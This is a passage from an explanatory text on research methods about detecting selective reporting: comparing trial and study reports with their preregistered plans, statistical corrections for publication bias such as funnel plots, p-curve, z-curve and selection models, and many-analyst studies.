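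An independent replication can change the estimate much more. If a finding has an even chance of being true and the replication has 90% power, a significant result raises the chance to 95%, and a null result lowers it to about 10%. These figures hold only if the replication would have been published whatever its result. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* models a scientific community that sees only published studies. With 50% power and all studies published, each positive study should multiply the odds that the claim is true by 10. If only a tenth of negative studies are published, each positive one should multiply the odds by just 2.6. If no negative studies are published, the positive ones provide no evidence about whether the claim is true.

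## Comparing a published report with its original plan

Readers have to guess much less if the researchers wrote down their plan before they had any results. Bem left no such record of his precognition experiments. Many countries now require researchers to register clinical trials, and many psychologists preregister their experiments by publicly posting a dated plan before they see the data. Anyone can then compare the article with the plan.

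### How to make the comparison

A team at Oxford worked out a detailed method for checking clinical trials, which Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, describe. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, used a similar checklist for psychology experiments. The steps are roughly these:

1. Find the plan. The article usually gives a registration number or a link. A full protocol is better than a registry entry, which is only a summary, and for a drug trial the regulator's file may be better still.
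2. Check the date. The plan should be older than the first data. Researchers can edit a registry entry later, so the Oxford team opened the entry's history and used the last version from before the trial began.
3. List what the researchers planned: the outcomes, when they would measure each one and which was primary (the main one), the sample size, the rules for excluding participants, and the tests, including any adjustments. It is best to do this before reading the results, because knowing them can make a vague plan seem to fit.
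4. Look for each item in the article, including its tables and appendices.
5. Mark each item as unchanged, omitted, added or changed, and note whether the authors disclose the difference.
6. Decide which differences weaken the claim. A change matters most if the researchers could have made it because of the results, and if readers can't see what the original plan would have shown.

Comparing a report with its plan is slow, and the Oxford team needed between one and seven hours for each trial. Claesen and colleagues set aside 11 of the 38 psychology plans they found. For four, they couldn't tell which document was the final plan, and the other seven lacked basic details, most often the statistical analysis. Authors also change their terms, for example from "racial prejudice" in the plan to "racial bias" in the article, so searching for the exact words isn't enough.

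It is easy to misread when an outcome was measured. In one hepatitis C trial, the researchers had planned to measure the virus four weeks after treatment ended. The Oxford team marked this outcome as missing from the article. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* said it was there, but they were looking at a result from the fourth week of a twelve-week treatment.

### An invented example

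Suppose the researcher in the flashcard study had registered a plan. Everything in this table is invented.

| | Registered plan | Published article | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | Test score after four weeks | Test score the next day | Changed, not disclosed |
| Other outcomes | Test score the next day; hours studied | Enjoyment of studying | Hours omitted and enjoyment added, not disclosed |
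| Sample | 80 students | 100 students | Changed, not disclosed |
| Exclusions | Students who miss a test | Students who miss a test, and three who never opened their flashcards | Added, disclosed, with results both ways |
| Test | Difference between average scores | Difference between average scores | None |

The change of main outcome is the most serious departure from the plan. The planned main outcome was the test score after four weeks, and the report omits it, which suggests that flashcards didn't help at that point. The next-day benefit may still be real, but the researcher had two test scores to choose from, which makes a false positive more likely.

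The missing hours matter because, if the flashcard group studied longer, the extra time could explain its higher scores. The enjoyment result doesn't weaken the main claim, but readers should treat it as an idea for another study.

A larger sample normally makes a study better. The 20 extra students are a problem only if the researcher checked the results from the first 80, found no significant effect and then added more students. The article doesn't say why the sample grew, so readers can't rule this out.

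The new exclusion looks bad because it removes the least motivated students from only one group. But the researcher reports the result with and without those three students, so readers can use the one that includes them.

### Antidepressant trials and the drug regulator's files

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is an unusually good source of original trial plans. Companies must register with the agency every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug, and state in advance how they will collect and analyze the data. They must later submit the results of that analysis and the raw data, which the agency's statisticians examine.

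*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these files with journal articles for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. An update with the same main title (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) did the same for 30 trials of four newer drugs, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

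| Drugs | FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgment | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 older | Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| 12 older | Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| 4 newer | Positive | 15 | 15 | – | 0 |
| 4 newer | Not positive | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

For the older drugs, the published articles covered 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) to be positive. In all 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's judgment, the planned primary outcome had not reached statistical significance. Nine of these articles omitted that outcome, and the other two reported it but gave more prominence to a positive result.

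The average effect of the older drugs was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the published average was inflated by 32%. For individual drugs the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. Turner and colleagues also give the FDA's figure for the published trials alone, 0.37. Unpublished trials therefore account for a little more than half of the gap (from 0.31 to 0.37), and the way authors reported the published trials accounts for the rest (from 0.37 to 0.41). Finding the unpublished trials would have corrected only part of the inflation.

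These results are still evidence that antidepressants work, since the effect of 0.31 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.35, well above zero. The unpublished trials were also large enough to learn from. Their median size was 146 patients, close to the 153 for published trials, but their average effect was only 0.15.

Reporting was better for the newer drugs. Articles agreed with the FDA on 7 of the 15 trials without a positive result, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs. The average effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, an exaggeration of about 21%. For the two newest drugs, both approved in 2013, Turner and colleagues found no selective reporting. They think rules on registering trials and reporting results probably played a major part, but the scandal over antidepressants might have led companies to improve anyway. With only four drugs, a change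 of practice at one or two companies could account for much of the difference.

The size of the remaining exaggeration also depends on which doses are included. When Turner and colleagues included only doses the FDA had clearly approved, the effect was 0.33 in both sources. But the FDA approves doses partly because they did well in the trials, so this restriction favors the results that companies had the least reason to hide.

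### Switched outcomes in medical journals

In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford tried to correct published trials as they appeared. They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and found undisclosed differences from the original plan in 58 (87%).

The researchers who ran these trials had planned 97 primary outcomes. In their articles, they reported 74 of these as primary and four as secondary, and omitted the other 19. They also omitted 367 of the 818 planned secondary outcomes, and added 365 new outcomes without saying that they were new. Two of the journals told COMPare that they did not have room for every planned outcome, but lack of space does not explain the omissions well, because the researchers added almost as many outcomes as they left out.

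The figure of 87% sounds worse than it is, because COMPare counted any undisclosed difference, and a missing secondary outcome often has little effect on a trial's main conclusion. More seriously, 13 of the trials (19%) omitted at least one primary outcome. COMPare did not test whether authors switched outcomes to get better results. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of earlier comparisons, eight of which had looked at this. In those, switching favored significant outcomes in half of the trials, and the reviewers thought the true share was probably higher because they often could not see the missing results.

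COMPare sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The Lancet* printed 16 of the 20 it received, after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all seven of theirs online. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 of theirs.

The editors gave several reasons. *JAMA*'s editors said that errors in a registry were mainly a matter for the people who run it. Those at the *New England Journal of Medicine* said that any interested reader could compare the documents, but this could take up to seven hours, and at the time a protocol from before the trial was publicly available for only 29 of the 67 trials. The editors of *Annals* wrote that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones, and that specifying them in advance is "not an altar at which to worship". That would be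 a fair objection to a ban on changes, but COMPare allowed them. It followed the CONSORT guidelines for reporting trials, under which authors may change an outcome if they say so and explain why, and it counted any disclosed change as correct reporting.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analyze the researchers' responses in a companion article, also titled *COMPare*. Twenty teams replied to the 23 published letters, and nearly all made mistakes about the rules, though some of their objections deserve an answer.

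One team, which had compared drugs for high blood pressure that is hard to treat, replied that it had published its analysis plan before "unblinding", when researchers learn which patients received which drug. COMPare insisted on using the plan made before the trial began. The team's argument has some force, since researchers who don't know who took which drug can't pick an outcome because one drug did better on it. But COMPare found that two registries and the protocol listed different sets of outcomes for this trial, and the article did not explain the discrepancies. A late change is easier to trust if the researchers report it and show that they were still blinded when they made it.

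Another team had measured depression and anxiety at several times over two years without listing those times in advance. COMPare counted 21 unplanned outcomes, and the team complained that this exaggerated the problem. In a way it did, because the same person's scores at 12 and 18 months are closely related and don't amount to two separate chances of a false positive. Still, researchers who choose the time of the main comparison after seeing all the scores can pick the one that gives the result they prefer, and only a plan that names the time prevents this.

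### Studies that nobody wrote up

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing antidepressant trials or journals had rejected them. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) could make that distinction in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, which followed 221 survey experiments run through TESS, a program in which American social scientists compete to put their questions to a representative sample of adults. TESS keeps a record of every study, so the researchers knew which ones to look for. They searched for articles and unpublished papers, then asked the remaining scientists what had happened to their results, as BITSS's *New Study Sheds Light on File Drawer Problem* describes.

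About half of the studies had been published. EASE's *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014), a summary from an association of science editors, reports that only 20% of those with null results were published, compared with about 60% of those with strong results. Reviewers had approved every proposal before the data existed, so the gap is hard to blame on poor study design.

Most of the gap in publication between strong and null results arose before any journal was involved. Researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones, so they wrote up at most about 40% of the null results. Since 20% of all null results were published, at least about half of those written up were published, which is not far below the rate for strong results.

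Journals may still be partly responsible, because scientists who expect a rejection have little reason to spend months on a paper. But a journal that starts welcoming null results will not receive many unless scientists know about the change and believe it is real. A search for unpublished manuscripts will miss most of these null results, because nobody wrote them up. A list of funded or registered studies is a better place to look.

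### Preregistered experiments in psychology

Claesen and colleagues compared 27 early preregistered studies, published in the leading journal *Psychological Science* from 2015 to 2017, with their plans. Two followed the plan in every respect, and one disclosed all of its differences. The other 24 had at least one difference that was not fully disclosed. Differences were most common in the statistical analysis (18 studies) and the rules for excluding participants (17).

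The Institute for Replication, a research network that checks published work, has now examined the same journal on a larger scale. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) covers 64 articles from 2024 and 2025, about 44% of those eligible. Sixty-seven independent teams tried to reproduce the results and compared the articles with any preregistered plans. Of the teams' 67 reports, 50 concerned an article with at least one preregistered study. In 42 of those 50 (84%), the article departed from the plan, and in 17 of the 42 the authors disclosed none of the departures.

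Preregistration has become normal at this journal, but disclosure doesn't seem to have improved. Among articles from 2024 and 2025 that departed from their plans, 40% disclosed none of the departures, compared with 36% of such studies in the earlier sample. The two projects used different checklists, so the small rise means little. The figures also don't measure whether the changes made results look better, and a departure can be trivial.

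Even an article that matches its plan may contain selected results, because plans leave things out. Brodeur and colleagues found that more than 90% of the plans specified the hypotheses, the primary outcome, the sample size or power calculation, the exclusion rules and the statistical model. Only a little more than half specified the variables the researchers would adjust for, and fewer than half described how they would clean the data. Fewer than 10% included a correction for testing several hypotheses. A researcher whose plan doesn't mention adjustments can try several and report the best one without departing from the plan.

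Shared data often don't fill this gap. Authors had made the final data set fully available for about three-quarters of the articles, but the raw data for fewer than half. Researchers have already removed participants and constructed variables by the time a data set is final, so a reader who has only that file can repeat the last test but can't see how many people a different exclusion rule would have kept. Some teams also found that shared files seemed to have changed after publication, which is another reason to look for a frozen, dated version.

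### When a change is reasonable

A departure from the plan is not evidence of misconduct. The data may violate the assumptions of the planned test, or a reviewer may notice a mistake in the plan. Other departures are accidents. Claesen and colleagues describe a team that planned to test 80 children, recruited one too many and said so in the article.

Some changes improve a study. In one of the trials that COMPare criticized, the researchers had planned to compare how long patients stayed in the hospital. They instead reported the length of stay for survivors and the number of days until death separately, because a difference in deaths could distort a single average. This makes sense, since a treatment that killed patients quickly would also shorten their average stay. But the article didn't mention the change, and the researchers explained it only in their reply to COMPare.

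The most useful disclosure includes the result under the original plan. One psychology team in the sample that Claesen and colleagues checked excluded eight participants under a rule in its plan, and then four more who had clearly ignored the instructions. It reported the two exclusions separately and added that keeping the four made no difference to any result, so readers don't have to decide whether the team was right to exclude them. When the original result differs from the new one, as it did for Petersen and colleagues after they removed two questions from their scale, readers at least know that the finding depends on the change.

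The result also has to be where readers will see it. Two of the newer antidepressant trials, both of desvenlafaxine, had no significant result when analyzed as planned. The company published them in one article, using a different method to handle patients who dropped out, and the combined result was significant. A researcher could defend the new method, but the conclusion depended on it. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the planned method, the effect was 0.10 standard deviations, with a p-value of .27. The article's abstract mentioned only the combined result, and the nonsignificant results of the separate trials first appeared on the fifth page of the results section.

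If researchers can't carry out the original analysis, readers have to rely on the reason for the change and on what the researchers knew when they made it. COMPare explained its own changes well. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes at the end of the study and said they had not planned them. One was the number of trials with a public protocol, which they added because editors had told them that protocols were more reliable than registries. COMPare put the correspondence online, so readers can check that reason.

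Authors may be able to explain a difference from the plan that their article doesn't mention. Claesen and colleagues sent their assessments to the authors whose articles they had checked, and changed some assessments after reading the replies. If no explanation is available, it is safest to treat an unplanned main outcome as exploratory and to assume that a missing planned outcome gave a null result.

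## Estimating what is missing from a body of studies

Most questions have no regulator's file or list of funded studies, so readers can't count the missing results. They can only look for signs of selection in the published results and estimate what the full set would have shown. The usual starting point is a meta-analysis, which averages the studies on a question and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Averaging many studies reduces chance errors, but if selection has made most of the published results too favorable, their average will be too favorable as well.

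Research on nudges offers a rare check on the methods for correcting such an average. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, that leaves people free to choose. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared 26 randomized trials from academic journals with 126 trials, involving 23 million people, that two "nudge units" had run for American government agencies. Nudges in the journal trials raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in the nudge units' trials. Both units kept a record of every trial, so selective publication can't have inflated the 1.4-point average. We can therefore ask how much of the gap a careful reader could have inferred from the academic trials alone.

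### How missing null results move an average

Suppose journals publish every significant result, but publish each null result only with probability b. In the flashcard study with 50 students per group, the standard error was 2 points, and we supposed that flashcards really add 2 points. Out of 1,000 such studies, about 170 would give a significant result, averaging 4.9 points, and 830 would give a null result, averaging 1.4 points. If b is 0.1, journals publish all 170 significant results but only 83 of the null ones, and the published average is:

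(170 × 4.9 + 83 × 1.4) / (170 + 83) = 3.8 points

In general, if P is the power, m₁ the average significant estimate and m₀ the average nonsignificant one:

published average = (P × m₁ + b(1 − P) × m₀) / (P + b(1 − P))

| b | Published average, 50 students per group | Published average, 200 students per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
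| 0 | 4.9 | 2.8 |

The average is fairly accurate if half of the null results are published, but badly wrong if only a tenth are. In the TESS survey experiments, scientists published about 20% of null results and 60% of strong ones, so b was about a third. At that rate, the average of the small flashcard studies would be 2.7 points. Selection inflates the average of small studies much more than that of large ones, and several of the methods below rely on this difference.

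### Funnel plots

A funnel plot shows each study as a dot, with its estimate on one axis and its standard error on the other. The precise studies cluster around the true effect and the imprecise ones scatter widely on both sides, so the dots form a funnel. When null results are missing, the wide end of the funnel is thin on one side. Egger's regression test measures this lopsidedness by fitting a line:

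estimate = β₀ + β₁ × standard error

Without selection, the slope β₁ should be close to zero. In the flashcard example with b = 0.1, the slope is about 1.1, because the published average rises from 2.6 to 3.8 points as the standard error goes from 1 to 2.

DellaVigna and Linos used the smallest effect that a trial had an 80% chance of detecting, a measure closely related to the standard error. Among the academic trials, the estimated effect rose by about one percentage point for each additional percentage point on this measure. The nudge units' trials showed no clear slope.

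The test assumes that the true effect is unrelated to the size of the study, but the two may be related for innocent reasons. Researchers who expect a large effect can reasonably plan a small study. When DellaVigna and Linos surveyed forecasters before releasing their results, the typical academic expected an average effect of 7 points in the journal trials, which would justify small samples. In-person nudges also had smaller samples than letters and emails, and seem to work better. A sloping funnel therefore shows that small studies found larger effects, but doesn't establish that selective reporting is the cause.

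### Results just past the threshold

A caliper test counts the results in narrow bands just above and just below the significance threshold. It assumes only that the number of results would change smoothly across the threshold if nobody selected them, since neither chance nor study design would be expected to produce many more results just above it than just below. An excess just above the threshold is therefore harder to explain without selection than an asymmetric funnel plot is.

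A count of results on either side of the significance threshold has to match the way selection works. DellaVigna and Linos found no pile-up just above the threshold when they counted every nudge in the academic trials. But most of those trials tested several nudges, and one significant result may be enough for publication. When they counted only the most significant result in each paper, nine papers had an estimate between 1.96 and 2.96 standard errors from zero, and only two had one between 0.96 and 1.96.

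A caliper test can detect selection, but it doesn't provide a corrected estimate of the effect. It also misses selection far from the significance threshold, such as when a researcher with many possible specifications reports one with p = .0005.

### P-curve and z-curve

P-curve, which Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons introduced in 2014, examines only the significant p-values. Like Jager and Leek's method, it relies on these clustering near zero when effects are real. An excess of very small p-values is therefore evidence that selection alone didn't produce the findings. The method assumes that a significant result's chance of publication doesn't depend on how small its p-value is.

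Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, recommend against using the p-curve tests in their current form. The current version converts each p-value into a score and adds up the scores, giving enormous weight to any p-value just under .05. Three studies with estimates 4, 3.4 and 1.964 standard errors from zero pass the test (p = .048), but rounding 1.964 to 1.96 makes the set fail (p = .198). The procedure also runs a second test on p-values below .025. A p-value that drops from just above that cutoff to just below it becomes the weakest entry in the second test, so stronger evidence from one study can weaken the overall result.

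They also object that researchers often treat passing the test as evidence that the whole literature is sound. The test's null hypothesis is that none of the studies has a real effect, so rejecting it shows only that at least one does.

Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, agrees that p-curve can behave in these ways but argues that it rarely does. When Simonsohn made every p-value in a simulated set slightly smaller, the verdict became weaker in only 0.2% to 2.8% of simulations. The p-curve app also shows how the result changes without the most extreme p-values, which would expose the rounding problem. This is a good defense against the rounding example, but a pass still means only that some effect is real.

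P-curve's estimate of average power is less reliable. It fits a single level of power to all the studies, and in an example by Morey and Davis-Stober, its estimate approaches 87% as studies are added, when the true average is 66%. Simonsohn attributes this error to a few studies with extremely high power and reports accurate estimates in simulations without them, but real literatures can contain such studies. According to the Replication Index blog post *Is z-curve just another p-curve* (2026), p-curve predicted that 91% of the replications in a large 2015 psychology project would succeed, and 36% did. The post's author, Ulrich Schimmack, helped develop a competing method, and replications can fail for reasons other than low power, but the gap is very large.

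Z-curve, the competing method, also uses only significant results but allows power to vary between studies. It treats the studies as a mixture of groups whose true effects are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 6 standard errors, and estimates the size of each group. It then calculates the share of all tests, including the missing ones, that would be significant. If the share of published results that are significant is much higher, null results are probably missing.

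Significant results contain little information about studies of nonexistent effects, because few of those studies reach significance. Erik van Zwet (2026), in *Concerns about the z-curve method*, simulated sets of 100 studies in which a quarter of the effects were zero and the rest were easy to detect. About 75 results in each set would be significant, with only about one from a nonexistent effect. Z-curve missed the nonexistent effects completely in 40 of 100 sets, and its 95% confidence interval for the share of significant tests contained the true value only 65% of the time.

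Schimmack replied that real literatures rarely look like this, and regards 50 significant results as enough. František Bartoš, another of z-curve's developers, said they had intended it for large collections of studies, and that its intervals come close to 95% coverage with 1,000 studies. Many meta-analyses have fewer than 50 studies in total, so z-curve is better suited to judging a journal or a field than a single question. Z-curve also overestimates power if researchers prefer to publish the larger of their significant effects, as *A Response to Pek et al.'s Commentary on Z-Curve* acknowledges.

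### Regression corrections

The line from Egger's test can also provide a corrected estimate. An infinitely large study would have a standard error of zero, and chance could not inflate its result, so the line's height at that point, β₀, estimates the effect without selection. This method is called the precision-effect test (PET). A variant, PEESE, uses the square of the standard error because, as studies get larger, inflation usually shrinks faster than a straight line implies. Analysts typically start with PET and switch to PEESE if PET finds an effect.

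In the flashcard example with b = 0.1, the published averages are 3.75 points at a standard error of 2 and 2.64 points at a standard error of 1. At a standard error of zero, PET's straight line gives an estimate of 1.5 points, and PEESE's line, fitted to the squared standard errors, gives 2.3. The true effect is 2 points, so PET corrects too much and PEESE too little, but both are much closer than the average of the small studies.

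Regression corrections have the same weakness as the funnel plot. If the small studies tested stronger treatments, these methods will remove a real difference along with the effect of selection. They also extrapolate beyond the data, which makes them imprecise. For the academic nudge trials, the regression by DellaVigna and Linos implies an effect of about 0.1 percentage points in a trial of unlimited size, with a margin of error of nearly 4 points.

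### Selection models

A selection model works backward from the published results to b and the true effect. If we knew that b was 0.1, we could count each published null result ten times. The 83 null flashcard studies would stand for 830, and the average would return to 2 points. In practice b is unknown, so the model estimates it together with the true effect θ. For a study with standard error s, the probability density of a published estimate x is:

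f(x) = w(x) × φ((x − θ)/s) / (s × (P + b(1 − P)))

Here w(x) is 1 if the estimate is significant and b if it is not, φ is the standard normal curve, and P is the study's power if the true effect is θ. A computer finds the values of θ and b that make the published results most probable. Since true effects usually differ between studies, most selection models estimate a distribution of effects instead of a single θ.

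DellaVigna and Linos applied a model of this kind to the academic trials, treating a trial as significant if at least one of its nudges was. They estimated b at 0.10 (standard error 0.13) and the average effect without selection at 3.9 points, instead of 8.7. A reader with only the academic trials could therefore have accounted for about two-thirds of the gap in average effects between the journals and the nudge units. Differences in the kinds of nudges explain most of the rest, because academics more often delivered them in person or redesigned the choice itself.

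They also ran the comparison in the other direction, starting from the nudge units' effects and simulating what journals would have published. The average rose from 1.4 to 3.4 points with the academics' small samples and selective publication, but stayed at 1.4 with the small samples alone. Low power increases the bias from selective publication, but it doesn't bias the average if every result is available.

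The corrected estimate of 3.9 points has a standard error of 1.9, so the effect could be anywhere from close to zero to more than 7 points. The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of true effects. Most meta-analyses assume a normal distribution, but DellaVigna and Linos found that it fitted badly. Their better-fitting model had two groups of trials, with 86% centered on an effect of 1.3 points and the other 14% on 19 points.

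### Bayesian averaging and the dispute over nudges

Regression gave 0.1 points for the academic trials and a selection model gave 3.9. Choosing between such methods after seeing the results creates another opportunity for selective reporting. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis, or RoBMA, avoids the choice by averaging over many models. The models differ in whether they assume that there is an effect, that true effects vary, and that there is selection. Those that assume selection include PET, PEESE and six selection models with different publication rules.

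Both answers to each question start with a probability of 50%, and models that better predict the published results then receive more weight. If one model estimated the effect at 0.20 and predicted the data three times as well as another that estimated it at zero, their weighted average would be 0.15.

In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications and reported an average of 0.43 standard deviations. They found signs of publication bias and calculated that the effect could be as low as 0.08 if the bias was severe, but they did most of their analysis without correcting for it. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues used RoBMA to correct the average and estimated it at 0.04, or 0.11 when they used only the most precise estimate from each study.

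The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is easy to misread. The published results were almost equally probable with and without an average effect, so they didn't show whether there was one. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimates, the results were about three times as probable with an average effect as without one. For nudges that only provide information, the results were 34 times as probable without an average effect as with one.

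Some nudges could work even if the average effect is zero, as Maier and colleagues say. The blog Data Colada objected that an average over such different interventions is meaningless. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) adds that the near-zero average depends on assuming that true effects are normally distributed. About 91% of the published estimates are positive, with many small ones and a few very large ones. A normal distribution centered near zero can match this only if about half of all true effects are negative and researchers hid most of the negative results. Alternatively, most nudges may do almost nothing, while a few do a lot and hardly any backfire. The published results alone can't show which explanation is right.

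DellaVigna and Linos found much the same pattern in the nudge units' complete records. They estimated that 78% of those trials came from a group with an average effect of 0.35 points and the rest from a group averaging about 5 points. This makes the second explanation quite plausible, but it doesn't show that the original 0.43 was right. Schimmack prefers to estimate the average true effect behind the significant positive results, which is 0.60 according to z-curve. An official choosing a new nudge doesn't know whether it will succeed, so the average over all nudges of that kind is more useful.

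Some of the variation is also an artifact of how outcomes were measured. The largest effect Schimmack examined, 3.08 standard deviations, came from a study in which a cafeteria served larger portions. Everyone who finished the main dish had eaten the same amount, so the standard deviation was very small and the standardized effect very large. The effect was about 0.80 when measured by the calories in the whole meal.

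### Corrections in four fields

In *Footprint of Publication Selection Bias on Meta-Analyses*, Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022) applied RoBMA to more than 68,000 meta-analyses containing over 700,000 estimates. For each meta-analysis, they calculated the probability that the average effect was not zero, before and after correcting for selection. The table gives the medians.

| Field | Meta-analyses | Probability of an effect, before | After | Effect size (d), before | After |
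|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 327 | 99.9% | 29.7% | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Psychology | 605 | 98.9% | 55.7% | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Environmental science | 199 | 99.8% | 70.7% | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Medicine | 67,386 | 38.0% | 29.7% | 0.24 | 0.13 |

Every meta-analysis started at a 50% probability of an effect, so a fall to 29.7% in economics is only weak evidence against one. It doesn't mean that 70% of economic effects are unreal. The 99.9% figure was also too high, because the method counts each estimate as independent. The median economics meta-analysis contains 66 estimates, many of which may come from the same data.

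Whether selection has affected medicine least, as Bartoš and colleagues conclude, depends on the measure. The median medical meta-analysis has only five estimates and showed little evidence of an effect even before correction for selection, so its probability of an effect could not fall far. The share of meta-analyses with strong evidence of an effect fell by about three-quarters in both medicine (from 20.2% to 5.3%) and economics (from 72.8% to 19.6%). The average effect size was overstated by a factor of 1.6 in medicine and 1.4 in psychology.

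In a single meta-analysis, RoBMA can't distinguish selection from other causes of differences between the results of small and large studies. Bartoš and colleagues argue that when the same pattern appears across thousands of meta-analyses, it probably reflects selection. That is reasonable, but another cause could also be common, since researchers in every field have reason to plan small studies when they expect large effects.

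Large replications suggest that the correction may be too small, at least in psychology. The correction reduced the median effect in psychology by 30%, while the median correlation in the SCORE replications was 60% smaller than in the original studies. The comparison is rough because SCORE covered several social sciences and tested only positive claims, whereas meta-analyses also include null results and minor outcomes.

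### Significant results in economics

In *Estimating the extent of selective reporting*, Bruns, Deressa and colleagues (2024) estimated how many results in economics would be significant without selective reporting. They took 70,399 estimates from 192 meta-analyses and approximated the true effect in each meta-analysis, using only the adequately powered studies where there were enough of them and PET-PEESE elsewhere. They then used that effect and the standard errors to calculate the expected number of significant estimates.

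About 57% of the published estimates were significant, when only about 24% should have been. The excess makes up 57.7% of the significant results. Even corrected averages tend to be too high, so Bruns and colleagues repeated the calculation assuming true effects half as large, which raised that share to 71.9%. Most of the excess results have p-values below .001, where a caliper test would not detect them.

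These figures combine the effects of publication bias, p-hacking and hypotheses that researchers wrote after seeing the results, and the method can't separate them. The method also doesn't show that 57.7% of the significant findings are false, since a researcher can exaggerate a real effect to make it significant.

The estimate depends heavily on assuming that each meta-analysis has one true effect. If a policy works in some countries and not in others, more results will be significant than would be expected from the average effect, and the extra ones will be counted as selectively reported. Bruns and colleagues tested this assumption by randomly dividing each meta-analysis into two or three groups, but the test could not reveal much because random groups have nearly the same average effect. They also tried a model in which effects vary, but they treated the variation as added imprecision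 in each estimate. That lowers the expected number of significant results, while real variation would usually raise it.

Including some extreme estimates that the main analysis left out lowers the figure to 43.9%, and doubling every standard error raises it to 72.1%. The figure is 35.7% for experiments and 58.4% for observational research, although the experimental sample is small. The evidence for a large excess is good, but the size of the excess is less certain than the range from 57.7% to 71.9% suggests.

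### When p-hacking reduces the bias

Most corrections assume that some results are missing but that the published estimates were reported honestly. P-hacking breaks this assumption because it changes the estimates themselves. Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, distinguish two kinds. Fast p-hacking changes the p-value a lot with each attempt, as when a researcher discards a failed experiment and runs it again. Slow p-hacking changes it a little at a time, for example through a different rule for outliers. They prove that, in their model, fast p-hacking always worsens the bias in published estimates, while slow p-hacking worsens it when selection is weak but reduces it when selection is strong.

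The flashcard studies show how this can happen. Suppose researchers who find a benefit between 3 and 3.9 points adjust their analysis until it just reaches the significance threshold of 3.9. If journals publish no null results, the published average falls from 4.9 to 4.5 points. The average falls because the adjustment adds only about half a point to each result, while the results that reached 3.9 by chance, which would otherwise be the only ones published, exaggerate the effect far more. If journals publish half of the null results, the same adjustments raise the average from 2.4 to 2.6 points.

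Cai and colleagues estimate that p-hacking may have reduced the bias in the nudge studies that Mertens and colleagues collected by as much as 54%, and increased it by 27% in research on whether development aid promotes growth. They call this evidence suggestive. It is weaker still for nudges, because the calculation assumes that true effects are normally distributed, and DellaVigna and Linos found that this assumption fitted their nudge trials badly.

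Slow p-hacking can also make a selection model correct too much. It moves results from just below the threshold to just above it, which makes null results look scarcer than they are and b look smaller. Even when p-hacking brings the average closer to the truth, it produces more false positives, so a reader who relies on a single study from that literature is no better off.

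## Giving the same data to several analysts

In a many-analyst study, the organizers give several researchers the same data set and question, and the researchers work independently and report what they find. This produces alternative analyses directly, whereas corrections for selective reporting use published results to infer what is missing. Because the data are the same, chance differences between samples can't explain any disagreement. The spread of the answers therefore measures how much the conclusion depends on the choice of analysis.

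In the first study to give several analysts the same data, 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, according to Bertran, Fogliato and Wu in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026). In a later study, 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses about stock trading. Gao and Xiao report in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) that the spread in results between teams was comparable to the statistical uncertainty within any single analysis. The finance study's organizers called this spread the "nonstandard error" because an article's standard error doesn't include it.

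Suppose we gave the data from the flashcard study, which found a 4-point benefit with a standard error of 2 points, to many analysts, and their estimates also had a standard deviation of 2 points. If we had no reason to prefer one analysis to another, the combined uncertainty would be √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. The benefit would be only 1.4 times its uncertainty, so it would no longer be statistically significant.

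### How to run a many-analyst study

The organizers first need a precise question. If they ask "Do flashcards help students?", analysts could use the test the next day or the one after four weeks, and could include everyone in the flashcard group or only those who opened their cards. A better question specifies the quantity to estimate, called the estimand, which here could be the average difference in four-week test scores between all students assigned to flashcards and all those assigned to rereading. Analysts can still decide how to treat outliers, what to adjust for and which model to use.

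*Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021) covers the whole process from recruiting analysts to reporting the results. In the largest such project so far, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026), each analyst had two tasks. Analysts first tested a claim, stated in words, in whatever way seemed best to them, and drew a single conclusion. After submitting it, they produced one estimate to compare with a specific number in the original article. For this second task, the organizers could specify which participants or which measure to use, but not the statistical model.

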